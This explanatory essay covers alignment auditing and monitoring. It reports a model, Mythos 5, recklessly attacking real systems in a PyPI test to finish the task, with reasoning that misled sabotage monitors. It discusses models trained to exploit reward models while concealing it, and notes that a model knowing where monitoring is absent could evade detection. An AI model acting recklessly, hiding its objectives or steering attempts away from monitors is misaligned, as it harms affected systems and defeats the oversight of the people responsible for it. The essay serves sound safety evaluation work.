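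In its December 2026 account of how it measures alignment, OpenAI describes testing models in artificial scenarios, replaying past traffic and monitoring real use. Artificial scenarios can include temptations that replays mostly lack, while replays are harder for a model to recognise as tests. Monitoring can catch misbehaviour that both missed, but only after release. All three can still miss the same kind of misbehaviour if their graders overlook it.

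### Looking behind the model's explanation

At first, Anthropic mostly accepted Mythos 5's reasoning as sincere and described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment. It later decided that it should not have made such strong claims about its models' beliefs based only on what they wrote.

To check the explanation, the researchers changed the evidence the model saw and restarted it from various points in the transcript. If Mythos 5 had attacked only because it thought the targets were simulated, clearer signs that they were real should have stopped it. These signs made the model more likely to acknowledge that it might do real harm, but hardly changed its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model, shown individual outputs from the incident without the earlier context, were much more likely to recognise that the system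 was real.

Anthropic also examined the model's activations and found weak evidence that some of its statements were inconsistent with its internal state, or more confident than that state justified. This evidence supported the other findings but would not have settled the matter alone. Inspecting a model's internals can be most useful when researchers already have a specific incident and explanation to check. Searching for an unknown flaw in a model with a clean record is harder because researchers do not know which patterns to look for.

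### Calibrating an audit

An audit is an open-ended investigation of a model by people or AI agents, who may talk to the model, inspect its internals and search its training data. An audit that finds nothing is hard to interpret unless the auditors know how often they would have found a flaw if there were one. To measure this, researchers train a known flaw into a model, give the model to auditors who do not know what the flaw is, and see whether they find it.

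In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether investigators could find an objective hidden in a language model. Reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training, sometimes favour the wrong things. The researchers wrote documents describing many such errors, some of them invented, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained a model to exploit these errors for high scores and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams investigated the model. The three with access to its internals and training data all found the hidden objective. The fourth could only converse with the model and did not find it.

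Later in 2025, Anthropic gave AI agents the same problem in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*. With tools like the human teams had, a single agent found the underlying cause at most 13% of the time. Pooling the findings of many separate investigations raised this to 42%. A different agent held many conversations to look for odd behaviour, and found seven out of ten planted behaviours.

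The zero-failure formula also applies to these results, with a missed flaw in place of a failed test. If auditors find all n planted flaws, the 95% lower bound on their detection rate is

0.05^(1/n)

For ten out of ten, this is 74%. An audit that misses a quarter of such flaws on average would find all ten about 6% of the time.

| Planted flaws found | 95% lower bound on the detection rate |
|---|---|
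| 3 of 3 | 37% |
| 7 of 10 | 39% |
| 9 of 10 | 61% |
| 10 of 10 | 74% |
| 59 of 59 | 95% |
| 299 of 299 | 99% |

Planted flaws, like the items in a test suite, have to be independent. The 56 altered models in AuditBench have only 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, each planted in several ways. An auditor who found the hidden behaviour in all 56 models could claim a detection rate of at least 95% if the flaws were independent, but only at least 81% if every version of a behaviour were equally easy to find.

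The auditors should also investigate some unaltered models without knowing which they are. If they know that every model has a flaw, they will keep looking until they find one, which they would be unlikely to do in an ordinary audit, where there may be nothing to find. Nobody would learn how often they raise false alarms, either.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that a model has a hidden flaw. If an audit detects 74% of flaws and always clears a sound model, a clean result lowers that chance to 1.3%. But the 74% comes from planted flaws and applies only to flaws like them. If half of the flaws that training might produce are of other kinds that the audit always misses, a clean result lowers the chance only to 3.2%. The developer cannot learn how many flaws are of other kinds by planting more of the same kind.

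A flaw that emerges in ordinary training may differ from every planted one. In the PyPI incident, for example, Mythos 5 acted recklessly to finish the exercise and had no secret objective for an auditor to uncover. Developers could improve the calibration by adding flaws that earlier audits missed. They could ask auditors who do not know about the incidents to investigate copies of the models that had those flaws.

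### Combining separate lines of evidence

Several imperfect checks can together give strong evidence. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, and that each of three checks would miss such a model 20% of the time. If the misses are independent, all three will miss it only 0.8% of the time. If a sound model always passes, passing all three lowers the probability of dangerous misalignment to about 0.04%.

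Now suppose there is a 10% chance that a single fault, such as the model's unexpected ability to hide its reasoning, would let a misaligned model pass every check. A misaligned model would then pass all three checks about 10.7% of the time, and the probability of misalignment after a clean result would be 0.56%, about 13 times higher than without this fault.

| Chance of a fault that defeats every check | Probability of misalignment after three clean checks | After four clean checks |
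|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.04% | 0.008% |
| 1% | 0.09% | 0.06% |
| 10% | 0.56% | 0.53% |

With a 10% chance of a shared fault, a fourth check barely lowers the probability, and no number of further checks can bring it below 0.52%. Cutting the chance of the shared fault to 1% lowers the probability much more. For Anthropic's four arguments, that means looking for stronger evidence against covert capabilities before adding a fifth argument that also assumes there are none.

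Anthropic's case for its safeguards differs in that it requires several things to go right in turn. A model that tried to cause harm would have to make several attempts, some of them would have to happen where Anthropic was monitoring, the monitors would have to detect at least one, and staff would have to respond in time. If each step has a 90% chance of going right given the ones before it, there is a 66% chance that all four go right. Repeated attempts make detection more likely. If the monitors have a 30% chance of detecting each attempt, they have a 97% chance of detecting at least one of ten. But this assumes that the attempts are independent, and a model that knew where monitoring was absent could make all ten attempts there.

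Safeguards that look separate can also fail together for mundane reasons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company's filters against help with biological weapons were off for eleven months in conversations where contractors gave feedback on its models. According to the Russian-language article *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), one internal setting had switched off both the filters and the logging, so the conversations never reached the monitors that might have revealed the problem. Anthropic reviewed the raw transcripts and found no clear malicious use, but concluded that it was more likely than it had thought to have other undiscovered problems.

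Anthropic gave Mythos 5 access to internal documents and asked it to assess the risk report's honesty. The model called the report mostly candid but wrote that one section was more reassuring than the full record justified, and that the report left out the most informative incident. Anthropic accepted the criticism as fair and published it. Such criticism can be useful because people can check it. The model's praise adds little to the case that it is aligned, since its alignment is in question and a reviewer can share the faults of what it reviews.

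In the PyPI incident, the model's biased reasoning could also have misled a monitor. When Anthropic later ran new monitors on the transcript, those that checked the model's reasoning for sabotage and recklessness missed the attack, because the reasoning led them to treat the internet as simulated. The company's new live monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour, and the cybersecurity filters on its released models would have blocked the attack. Those filters were off during the test, as is standard when measuring a model's hacking ability.
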